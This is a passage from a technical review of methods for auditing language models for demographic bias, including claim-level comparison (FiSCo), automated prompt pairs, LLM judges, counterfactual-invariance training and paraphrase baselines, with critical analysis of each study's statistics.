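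GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people than white people, and about gay people than straight people, across 500 continuations per group and context. It was more negative about men in sentences about reputation and about women in sentences about jobs. The regard classifier used to measure this was trained on only 212 labelled samples of at most one sentence each. It classified just under 80% of 30 test samples correctly, which is little evidence that it works on a page of advice.

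Auditors still use these measures. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) combines sentiment, regard and a classifier for toxic language. But recent models rarely write anything toxic. In *HALF* (2025), average toxicity scores ranged from 0.0010 for Claude 4 to 0.0023 for a small Llama model, which leaves little toxicity to compare.

Sentiment scores have a similar problem when an assistant is polite to everyone. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) asked GPT-4 and a Llama model 30 career questions per identity, and both responded positively to every identity. The audit did find differences in warmth and especially in hedging. But if a model recommended a technical course to women and a management course to men in equally friendly words, these scores would not show the difference.

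### Checking answers claim by claim

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, developed a method at Amazon called FiSCo that compares the advice itself. A language model splits each answer into separate claims. It then checks every claim in one answer against the whole of the other answer, in both directions, and gives it one of three labels:

- *Entailment*: the other answer fully supports the claim.
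- *Contradiction*: the other answer conflicts with it.
- *Neutral*: the other answer does neither.

With C_E, C_C and C_N as the number of claims under each label, the similarity of two answers r₁ and r₂ is

S(r₁, r₂) = (α·C_E + β·C_N + γ·C_C) / (C_E + C_N + C_C)

By default α is 1 and the other two weights are 0, so S is the share of all claims that the other answer supports.

Suppose a software engineer, named Emily in one prompt and Jake in the other, asks how to advance. The model tells Emily to take a master's degree in computer science, find a mentor, and wait a year before asking for a promotion. It tells Jake to take a master's degree in engineering management, find a mentor among the senior managers, and ask for a promotion now.

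| Advice to | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | Take a master's in computer science | Neutral |
| Emily | Find a mentor | Entailment |
| Emily | Wait a year before asking for a promotion | Contradiction |
| Jake | Take a master's in engineering management | Neutral |
| Jake | Find a mentor among the senior managers | Neutral |
| Jake | Ask for a promotion now | Contradiction |

The mentor claims show why the method checks both directions. Jake's answer supports Emily's advice to find a mentor, but Emily's answer does not support Jake's advice to find one among the senior managers. One claim in six has support, so S = 1/6, or about 0.17. S rises to 0.42 with β = 0.5 and to 0.67 with β = 1. Xu and colleagues suggest β = 1 for tasks with moderate stakes, such as rewriting a text. But in their tests the p-values became unstable as β approached 1, and they also advise keeping β below 0.8.

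The default weights treat omissions and contradictions alike and count every claim equally. If two answers on heart disease share four pieces of advice and only one also recommends a cholesterol-lowering drug, eight of the nine claims have support, so S is 0.89. S would be the same if the extra advice were to drink more water. An auditor therefore has to read the claims as well as the score, which the labels make easy by marking the advice that only one person received.

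Xu and colleagues use a similar pair of sentences to show the weakness of older measures. One is about a woman planning a master's in computer science, and the other about a man planning one in engineering management. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using embeddings, gives them a similarity of 0.95, while FiSCo gives 0.27. Xu and colleagues suggest that the different degrees may be a sign that the model pushes women towards more technical training and men towards leadership. But the woman is a software engineer and the man a mechanical engineer, so gender may not be the reason for the difference.

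### From pairs of answers to groups

To compare two groups, FiSCo takes k answers for each and, like Rauba and colleagues' test, sets the similarity of answers across the groups against the similarity within them. Pairs that cross the groups give k² scores, and pairs inside a group give k(k−1) scores over both groups. *Welch's t-test*, which allows the two sets of scores to have different variances, compares the averages:

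t = (mean between − mean within) / √( σ_b²/k² + σ_w²/(k(k−1)) )

Here σ_b² and σ_w² are the variances of the between-group and within-group scores. If each group has ten answers, the between-group scores average 0.35, the within-group scores average 0.40, and both have a standard deviation of 0.15, then t is about −2.3 and the p-value is about 0.02. FiSCo would report a difference for this question because the p-value is below its threshold of 0.05.

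If the distance between two answers is 1 − S, the numerator equals minus half the energy distance, so an auditor can keep the claim-level scores and get a p-value from a permutation test instead.

### How often FiSCo is right

Xu and colleagues tested FiSCo's similarity score on 383 cases, each with a reference answer and two others. Annotators decided which of the two was closer in meaning to the reference, or whether they were equally close. The score matched their judgments in 80% of cases, compared with 77% for the best embedding method and 61% for counting shared words. The annotators agreed only modestly with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.395 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

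The score also depends on which model checks the claims. When three other models replaced the original Llama checker on 400 pairs of answers, their scores had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 with the original scores. With correlations at that level, many pairs would change places in the ranking, although Xu and colleagues call this high consistency.

The group-level test used 82 questions, although an appendix gives the number as 30. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two sets of ten answers for one persona and a third set for a different persona. The task was to identify which sets came from different personas. The table gives each method's share of correct decisions for gender, and its average over gender, age and race.

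| Method | Different personas (gender) | Same persona (gender) | Overall (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiSCo | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Toxicity | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Regard | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment consistency | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The overall score gives equal weight to the two kinds of decision, so a method that always gave the same verdict would score 0.50. The toxicity measure is close to such a method because it almost never detects a difference. Huang and colleagues' sentiment measure scored 0.61, the highest of the tone scores. FiSCo had the best average, but for gender alone, cosine similarity scored 0.73 and FiSCo scored 0.70.

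The personas in this test differed in much more than gender. In a career-planning question, for example, the woman had recently graduated and the man was middle-aged with over ten years of experience. Good advice for them would differ whatever their gender, so the test works as a positive control. FiSCo still missed about a quarter of the differences.

FiSCo's false alarms are a bigger problem. It reported a difference in 37% of same-persona comparisons for gender, 33% for age and 34% for race, although a test at the 5% level should do so in about 5%. It was only about twice as likely to report a difference when the personas differed as when they were the same.

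With ten answers per group, the t-test treats 190 similarity scores as independent, although they come from only 20 answers. This causes less error than one might expect, because a single odd answer, such as a refusal, lowers the between-group and within-group averages by about the same amount. It enters 10 of the 100 between-group scores and 9 of the 90 within-group scores, which is a tenth of each.

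A simple case confirms this. Suppose a model gives answer A or answer B with equal probability, and S is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Welch's test then finds a difference only if the groups' counts of A answers differ by at least five, which happens by chance 4% of the time.

The dependence is thus unlikely to explain a false-alarm rate above 30%. The sets of answers may have differed for another reason, such as GPT-4o writing each set of ten in a single run. Answers in the same set would then resemble one another more than answers in different sets. A permutation test would not fix this, because the answers would not be exchangeable. Each answer should instead be generated in a separate run, and the false-alarm rate checked again.

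### Rates for nine models

Xu and colleagues then applied FiSCo to nine models, using questions that people might ask about careers, money or colleagues. The table shows the share of questions with a significant difference between groups.

| Model | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 10% | 13% |
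| Llama 3 70B | 13% | 33% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 31% | 19% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26% | 21% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 37% | 21% |
| Jurassic | 26% | 19% | 17% |

Claude 3 Sonnet's 5% rate on gender is what a sound test at this threshold would find in a model with no gender differences. Even the 10% rates are weak evidence, because with about 80 questions and no real differences, chance alone would produce a rate of 10% or more in roughly one in 20 audits.

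Only one of the table's 27 figures (Mistral 7B on race) is above the matching false-alarm rate from the persona test, so the whole table would be in doubt if those rates applied to the benchmark. They may not apply, because the conditions differed. In the benchmark, Xu and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so answers within a group varied mainly because the names in the prompts varied. The table's figures therefore indicate whether answers differ more across groups of names than within them, but leave out the random variation that users see at ordinary temperatures.

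Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally less biased and recommend them, but their table only partly supports this conclusion. Llama 3 70B has a much lower rate than the 8B version for gender but higher rates for age and race. GPT-4o also has higher rates than GPT-3.5 Turbo for age and race.

### Building and scoring prompt pairs at scale

An audit also needs many prompts, and writing good pairs by hand is slow. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, automated the writing in their testing framework, CAFFE. They started with CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence applies a stereotype to a disadvantaged group and the other applies it to an advantaged one. GPT-4o mini reduced each pair to a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and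 straight men. Two of the researchers checked and corrected the results. GPT-4o mini then turned each topic and its two groups into prompts that ask a question, seek a recommendation, give a direction or request a clarification.

To decide how many prompts each triple needed, Parziale and colleagues tracked the variety of words, measured as entropy divided by the number of tokens. They stopped when new prompts no longer raised it noticeably and settled on 12 prompts per triple and intent, or 72,384 pairs. This stopping rule is doubtful because the entropy of n tokens cannot exceed log₂ n, so the ratio shrinks towards zero as the text grows, however varied the prompts are.

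CAFFE scores the similarity of a model's answers to a pair of prompts and fails the model if the score is below a threshold, here 0.9. Parziale and colleagues tried three similarity measures on 10,858 pairs. With latent semantic analysis, which represents texts by the words that tend to occur together, GPT-4o mini failed on 75% of pairs, Mistral-7B on 88% and Llama-2-7B on over 92%. With cosine similarity between BERT embeddings, each model failed on fewer than 10%. The researchers chose latent semantic analysis because it found the most violations, but this is a poor criterion because a measure that failed every pair would do best on it.

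There is no baseline from repeated answers to the same prompt, so we can't tell how much of the 75% is due to the change of group. FiSCo's within-group scores provide such a baseline, despite the faults of its test.

The lack of a baseline also affects CAFFE's comparison with METAL, an earlier testing tool. Llama-2's failure rate in toxicity detection was about 0.32 under METAL and 0.94 under CAFFE. In sentiment analysis, it was 0.68 under METAL and 0.99 under CAFFE. Parziale and colleagues present the higher rates as better detection of failures, but the two tools use different prompts and scores, so CAFFE may simply have a stricter threshold. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between answers are appropriate and that a human tester has to make the final judgement.

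Many of the paired prompts call for different answers. For example, CAFFE pairs a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men with the same question about straight men. A good answer about gay men might discuss stigma that straight men do not face, so low similarity between the two answers could indicate a well-informed model.

*SCOPE* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of prompts made in the same way. It has 120,640 pairs on 1,438 topics, with 1,536 group labels and nine types of bias. About a third of the prompts concern race and 4% concern disability. SCOPE is a dataset rather than an audit, but the paper includes a demonstration that compares Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the two prompts in each of ten pairs. It compares them by length and by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear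 in either. The overlap was modest, which the paper treats as a sign of potential differential treatment, again without a same-prompt baseline.

With ten answers to each prompt and ten claims per answer, FiSCo needs 190 comparisons of 20 claims each, or 3,800 claim checks, for every prompt pair. Scoring all of SCOPE this way would take about 460 million checks, so an auditor would have to work with a sample.

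### Language models as judges

A cheaper way to assess content is to have a language model score the answers against a rubric. *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark for disability bias, measures sentiment and regard, and also uses a model as a judge to rate relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. A judge can also compare two answers. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), GPT-4 read pairs of professional documents that a model had written from prompts in two gender-associated styles of language. It decided which author seemed more competent, senior, intelligent and powerful, or called a tie. The researchers randomised the order of the documents because a judge may favour a document for its position.

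Judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), the agreement score for social-bias labels was 0.79 between the judge and the majority of annotators, and 0.74 among the annotators. Agreement with the judge rose to 0.97 after annotators reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with it, this time seeing its label and reasoning. The paper rightly warns against treating the 0.97 as independent agreement.

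*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compared a judge's ratings of 198 answers with human ratings. The rank correlation was 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Both figures exceed the agreement between annotators, probably because the researchers compared the judge with the average of three human ratings, which is less noisy than a single rating.

Judges are not fully consistent either. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) ran a GPT-5.4-mini judge twice on the same 200 answers at temperature zero, and 6% of its stereotype labels changed, mostly for long answers near the cut-off. An audit with this judge could therefore find a flip rate of about 6% even if the answers for men and women were identical.

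Judges can also be biased, which is a more serious problem for fairness audits. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias, including bias related to gender, race and answer length, and found that even strong models were highly susceptible to several of them. A judge can match human ratings well overall and still favour one group.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, measured this kind of bias in a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer and so acts as a judge during training. They gave it identical answers under two prompts that differed only in race or gender. The model scored the answer higher under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%. An auditor can run the same check on any judge, or remove the attribute before judging, as Sheng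 and colleagues did for human raters in 2019 by replacing each group's name with "XYZ".

### Training a model to treat both prompts alike

Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to know whether ordinary training makes a model's answers depend more on race and gender, and how to prevent it. They built 2,582 counterfactual pairs from existing collections of user requests, health questions and facts about people. A language model then labelled each pair under a policy that they had developed with domain experts:

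- *Invariant* (1,737 pairs): both people should get the same answer, as with cooking instructions.
- *Dependent* (379 pairs): a correct answer needs the attribute, as with a request for notable female filmmakers.
- *Agnostic* (466 pairs): either approach is reasonable, as with advice before a blind date.

CAFFE and SCOPE have no such labels. A third of the pairs in this collection did not require identical answers, so an audit that counts every difference as unfair would misjudge many of them.

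The researchers began with a small model, Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on conversations that never referred to a person. They then trained it on invariant pairs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. As the model became more helpful, its answers also depended more on race and gender.

The reward model was part of the cause. It scored each answer higher under the prompt that had produced it, by 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, so GRPO trained the model to tailor its answers. The reward model also gave white and male prompts a bonus of about 0.24 points, but this does no harm by itself, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt and a constant bonus cancels out.

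Demir and colleagues tried four remedies, including *Response Matching*, which penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions after the two prompts. *Reward Symmetrization* swaps the gender or race words in each answer, scores the result under the other prompt, and averages the two rewards. *Reward Expectation Matching* pushes the average rewards for the two prompts closer together. But rewards under different prompts may not share a scale, so a gap between the averages need not reflect a difference between the answers.

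The fourth remedy, *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching*, avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let y be an answer to prompt x, y′ an answer to the altered prompt x′, r the reward, E the average over sampled answers, and τ the operation that swaps the gender or race words. The method minimises

½ · ( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )² + ½ · ( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )²

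If x mentions a woman, the first bracket compares the rewards of answers written for her with the rewards of answers written for a man and then reworded to be about a woman. Any bonus or penalty that the reward model gives the woman's prompt applies to both sets of answers, so it cancels.

Three language models served as judges. Each compared one answer with a hypothetical answer to the same prompt with the attribute swapped, and gave 0 to 4 points on each of four criteria: the same core advice, the same assumptions about ability, the same tone, and no unrequested remarks about the attribute. The final score is the median of the three judges' average points, multiplied by 25. For example, averages of 3.75, 3.5 and 2.75 give a score of 87.5 out of 100.

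Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four criteria, and the fourth remedy scored highest overall. All the remedies kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but none made the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. The ordinary GRPO model looked unbiased on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, so a test of that kind would not have revealed the problem.

Response Matching shows how poorly a token-level divergence can reflect content. One prompt asked about the role of a male change management executive, and another asked the same about a female one. The average divergence between the next-token distributions was only 0.007, but the answer about the man described managing organisational change, while the answer about the woman added responsibility for gender inclusion. The judges gave the pair 27 out of 100. A few tokens can change the subject of an answer, and averaging over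 hundreds of tokens hides their effect.

The researchers also trained on a mixture that included dependent pairs, applying the remedies only to the invariant ones. The judges' scores for dependent answers fell under ordinary GRPO but held steady with the remedies. On the difference-awareness benchmark from Wang and colleagues, however, the model trained with the fourth remedy gave fewer correct answers than the ordinary GRPO model to questions that call for a distinction between groups.

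The judges' scores are noisy. For the model's answers to invariant pairs before reinforcement learning, all three judges gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.26. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, so the judges would often have agreed by chance. Demir and colleagues point out that averaging over many pairs reduces this noise, but it would not remove an error that all three judges share.

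Judging one answer at a time creates such an error. Advice to take a master's degree in computer science looks sensible for Emily, and so does advice to take one in engineering management for Jake. A judge who reads each answer separately doesn't know that the other person received different advice, and could give both full marks. The training objective has the same gap, because two answers can earn equal rewards while recommending different careers. The high scores for the fourth remedy are therefore good evidence of fewer visible stereotypes and unrequested remarks, but weaker evidence that both people get the same advice. Testing that would require comparing the paired answers, using a method such as FiSCo's claim check with a sound baseline.

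## Separating the attribute's effect from that of any rewording

Replacing "Emily" with "Jake" changes the wording of a prompt as well as the gender of the person in it. Language models often respond to irrelevant changes in wording, so the change in wording alone may cause some or all of the difference between the two answers. Before attributing the difference to gender, an auditor needs to know how much an irrelevant change in wording would have changed the answer.

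### How much harmless rewording changes answers

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested seven models on trivia questions, reading comprehension and detecting abusive statements. They changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, added typing errors, and paraphrased the questions. Llama2-chat wrongly answered yes to "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?" but correctly answered no when they typed the question in capitals. They ran the models at temperature zero, so random sampling does not explain the change.

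To measure such changes, they compared the model's score on each original question, s, with its average score on the rewordings, s′, using a normalised version of a statistic called Cohen's h:

H = (2/π) · ( arcsin √s′ − arcsin √s )

H runs from −1 (the model got the original right and every rewording wrong) to 1 (the reverse). On the trivia questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama3-Instruct had an average H of −0.04, but the average absolute value of H was 0.15. Rewording corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong, so accuracy fell only from 0.37 to 0.33. Paraphrases had a larger effect than typing errors and formatting changes on all three kinds of task.

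*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found the same mixture of gains and losses in two 7-billion-parameter models. Paraphrasing lowered their accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark by 0.06 to 0.10.

Some of this apparent fragility comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, with 12 prompt templates. It attributes much of the variation to rigid scoring rules, which mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. When a language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, performance varied much less between templates. The tasks included open-ended questions, so the finding applies to free text too.

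But judges are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that their verdicts change when researchers rephrase the judging instructions without intending to change the meaning. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that a raw count of disagreements after rewording also includes the judge's own inconsistency. For *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), researchers added typing errors and informal spelling to answers that four judges rated for bias. In all 25 test conditions, the judges mistook neutral answers for biased ones more often than they overlooked real bias. The same problem could arise in an audit if a model answered one group in a more casual style.

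*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) separately measures how chance and wording affect long answers. The researchers asked the models each question about H5N1 bird flu 30 times, and also rephrased it in five ways that prompt for step-by-step reasoning. *Repeatability* is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt. For *reproducibility*, they averaged the embeddings of the 30 answers to each rewording and compared the five averages.

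The repeatability and reproducibility scores cannot be compared directly, because reproducibility is computed from averages of 30 answers, and averaging removes most of the chance variation. Suppose two answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.80. If rewording had no effect, the averages would have a similarity of about 0.99. If rewording had a clear effect and lowered the similarity between the underlying average answers to 0.90, the reproducibility score would still be about 0.89. A reproducibility score above the repeatability score is therefore not evidence that rewording changes the answers less than chance does.

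### Every edit changes the wording too

*Compared to What?* uses an idea from causal inference to explain why this matters for audits. Consider the effect of losing ten kilograms on a person's life expectancy. It depends on whether the person exercised, dieted or fell ill, so the question has no single answer. Statisticians call these different *versions* of a treatment. They can ignore the versions only under a condition called *treatment variation irrelevance*, which says that every version leads to the same outcome. If Y(a, k) is the outcome when someone sets the attribute to a using version k, the condition is

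Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′

In a prompt, a might be "female" and k the words that convey it, such as "she", "28F" or the name Emily. Each wording also affects sentence structure, word frequencies and whatever else the model associates with those words. Coupled sampling removes variation due to chance but not these differences.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that the versions differ. They used 14.8 million prompts to ask three models for advice on health, pay and the law, in situations where the user's race and gender should not matter. They signalled race with a name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation, or a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English. For each cue, they measured how the answers changed from those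 given without a cue, then correlated these changes.

The changes correlated at 0.98 between Black and White users with the same type of cue, but at only 0.66 between different cues for the same group. The type of cue thus affected the answers more than the race it conveyed. Part of the 0.98 probably comes from text that both groups' prompts share, such as the line giving the user's name.

The choice of cue also affected the conclusions about bias. In 8 of 9 combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor using one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Some of these reversals are unimportant, because some cues had close to a million prompts per task, enough to make a tiny gap statistically clear, and the gaps for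 names were mostly near zero. The open model OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect when asked, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models, so the wording seems to have had an effect without any recognition of race.

An auditor can specify the edit exactly, for example as a change from "28F" to "28M", but the result then applies only to that edit. Testing many versions of the edit shows whether the effect is stable across them. *Compared to What?* instead measures how much a harmless edit of the same size changes the output, and counts only the part of the attribute edit's effect that exceeds this amount.

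### A paraphrase of the same size

The method in *Compared to What?* needs two altered versions of each prompt pᵢ. In the targeted version, pᵢ′, the researchers change the attribute. In the paraphrase, pᵢ″, GPT-5.2 rewords the original while changing the same share of its tokens. One patient in the data is a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes 1 token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaces "somewhat" with "fairly". For each case, the test computes

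Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

where d is a divergence, such as the JSD, between the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero.

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the attribute edit does, because larger edits change more answers. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, Llama-3.1-8B switched its answer about whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they changed 60% of the tokens. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the effect of gender, and comparing a complete change of style with a light paraphrase would overstate the effect of style.

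As a positive control, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the model, "Is this patient male?" The 8-billion-parameter Llama changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter one in 96%, which were 84 and 96 percentage points higher than the rates for paraphrases. As a negative control, they added one year to the patient's age and asked the same question. With the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth showed one that was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.046).

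This positive control shows only that the method can find an enormous effect, but the effects in dispute are small. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. As a more demanding check, they then planted racial gaps of known size in the emergency rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the analysis could have missed a real gap of that size.

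Other harmless edits can serve as a baseline. *Compared to What?* adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." Vohra and Ravikiran changed a candidate's hobby or neighbourhood, and also measured the effect of the order in which they listed the candidates. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of a name on rank was 0.049. The difference between those two figures was within the margin of error, but the comparison shows that a demographic effect can be small compared with the effect of an arbitrary choice such as list order.

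### What survives the comparison

*Compared to What?* applies the paraphrase baseline to five existing datasets, with these main results.

| Dataset | Model | Change | Result against matched paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | DeepSeek-R1, 8B | Gender | 14.9% of answers flip, against 14.1% (p = 0.27) |
| MedQA | DeepSeek-R1, 70B | Gender | 7.4% flip, against 6.0% (p = 0.04) |
| MedPerturb | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Gender, style | 5 of 120 tests significant |
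| Q-Pain | GPT-2 Large | Race and gender | 5 of 28 group differences significant, 4 of them with a significant paraphrase effect |
| DiscrimEval | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Gender, race, age | 0 of 14 contrasts significant on either model |
| Bias-in-Bios | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Gender | Clear shift away from "professor" for women |

The test used 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, in which the patient's gender should not affect the answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, swapping the gender changed about seven more answers than paraphrasing did. Someone who saw only the 14.9% figure might have called the model biased, though it was roughly as sensitive to an ordinary change of wording. The larger model was more stable overall, but the gender swap changed about 13 more answers than paraphrasing did, a significant difference. A gender swap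 is therefore not equivalent to a paraphrase for every model.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how models and clinicians respond to altered patient descriptions. Both judge whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests. The original conclusion was that changes of gender and style influenced models more than clinicians. The reanalysis covered 100 descriptions and four changes: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful ones such as "really". Each change was tested on the three questions with five measures and two models, giving 120 tests. Five results were significant. All came from adding colourful language on the smaller model, and none came from changing gender.

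The researchers also checked whether the answers differed by more than sampling noise. They drew ten answers to every prompt and used a permutation test to compare the answers before and after each change. In 14 of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, the difference was larger than chance would explain. But 12 of those 14, including the two gender swaps on the larger model, had no significant effect on any measure when compared with paraphrases. An auditor who had controlled only for random sampling would have reported these 12 as effects of gender or style.

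The paraphrase baseline may not be the only reason those 12 were removed. The noise test checks whether two sets of sampled answers differ. The paraphrase test checks whether one change has a larger average effect than another, which is harder to establish, and two of its five measures use token probabilities instead of sampled answers. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences from that of the baseline.

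Q-Pain is a set of descriptions of patients in pain, which a 2021 study used to show that GPT-2 denied treatment more often to some groups, particularly Asian men. A replication confirmed this pattern and found that paraphrases also shifted the probability of denial. The paraphrase result is only weak evidence against racial bias, because changing the patient's race could still have a much larger effect. In a separate regression that compared the two effects directly, changing a male patient from White to Asian did not make GPT-2 significantly less likely to offer treatment than a matched paraphrase did (p = 0.43).

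Newer models behave differently on these cases. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on Q-Pain and on six cases of their own. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Their baseline was repeated runs of the same prompt rather than paraphrases. Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than rerunning the prompt did, but by a median of only half a percentage point.

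### Shifts that do not flip an answer

A flip rate counts a change only when the answer itself changes. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes", so an auditor who compares the most likely answers finds no flip. But a user who samples an answer is now three times as likely to get "no". The JSD is above zero for this shift, at about 0.02 bits.

Sampling the answers helps less than one might expect. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derived how often two independently sampled yes/no answers differ when "yes" has probability p after one prompt and q after the other:

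expected flip rate = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

The first two terms add up to the rate at which rerunning the same prompt changes its answer, averaged over the two prompts. The attribute adds only the square of its effect. In the example, the expected flip rate is 18.5%, of which 17.5 points come from disagreement between reruns and 1 point from the shift of 0.10. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a flip rate no higher than the rerun rate is not evidence of fairness.

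Measures that use the probabilities directly are more sensitive than the flip rate. In simulations for *Compared to What?*, the JSD detected moderate effects reliably, while the flip rate detected them about as often as its false-alarm rate of 5%. The gap was largest when nearly all the answers were the same. For example, the smaller Llama model classified 99 of the 100 MedPerturb patients as needing resources, so a flip rate could detect little.

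In the Bias-in-Bios experiment, researchers gave Qwen3-32B the professional biographies of 4,472 people and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gendered words flipped 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, and the excess in JSD was 0.005. Both differences look small, but neither measures whether the changes favoured men or women.

For the direction, the researchers used regression. Let yᵢ′ be the log-odds of "professor" after the gender swap and yᵢ″ the log-odds after the paraphrase. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse". Let dᵢ be +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. The model is

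yᵢ′ − yᵢ″ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is the part of the difference that gender does not explain. With this coding, β is the average shift towards "professor", after reversing the sign for swaps from female to male. If swapping words in either direction happened to make "professor" more likely, that effect would cancel out, provided the two directions were equally common. What remains depends on which way the gender changed.

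The estimate was about −0.49 for Qwen3-32B and −0.52 for Qwen3-8B. A shift of −0.49 multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.61, so a probability of 50% would fall to 38%. But most biographies were far from 50%. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, and at log-odds of 10 the same shift changes the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points. If the log-odds were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 17.5, the shift would flip only about 1.1% of answers. The association between gender and occupation is therefore systematic but would rarely change this model's final choice.

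Regression works best when the change has two opposite directions, such as male to female and female to male, and when the auditor can state in advance which direction to expect. It misses effects that cancel out across cases. A divergence such as the JSD can detect these effects, so an audit needs both kinds of measure.

### A small effect that always points one way

An attribute can harm a group even if its effect is no larger than that of a paraphrase. Suppose a model refers each male patient to a specialist with probability 0.5, and changing the patient to female lowers this to 0.4. Paraphrasing a description also changes the probability by 0.1, but upward for half the patients and downward for the other half.

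The gender swap and the paraphrase have the same JSD in every case. Both have an expected flip rate of 50%, the same as rerunning the original prompt. Testing whether the swap changes answers more than paraphrases do would therefore show no effect, however many patients were included. Yet women would receive 10 fewer referrals per 100 patients, while paraphrasing would leave the overall number of referrals unchanged.

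A signed test would detect this, and Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend McNemar's. It uses only the pairs in which the answer changed and counts how many changed in each direction. If gender had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally common. In this example, 60% of the changes would go against women, and about 390 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting this imbalance.

DiscrimEval asks for yes/no recommendations in 70 high-stakes decisions about people. Describing the person as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 relative to a white man aged 60, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. The average shifts for Asian, Hispanic and Native American people were also positive, between 0.69 and 0.89, while the shift for people aged 100 was −0.72. The researchers tested 14 such contrasts, but only with measures that ignore direction.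 None exceeded the paraphrase baseline, but that does not rule out a consistent preference. An average shift of 1.00 is hard to dismiss without knowing whether paraphrases also pushed the answers in one direction.

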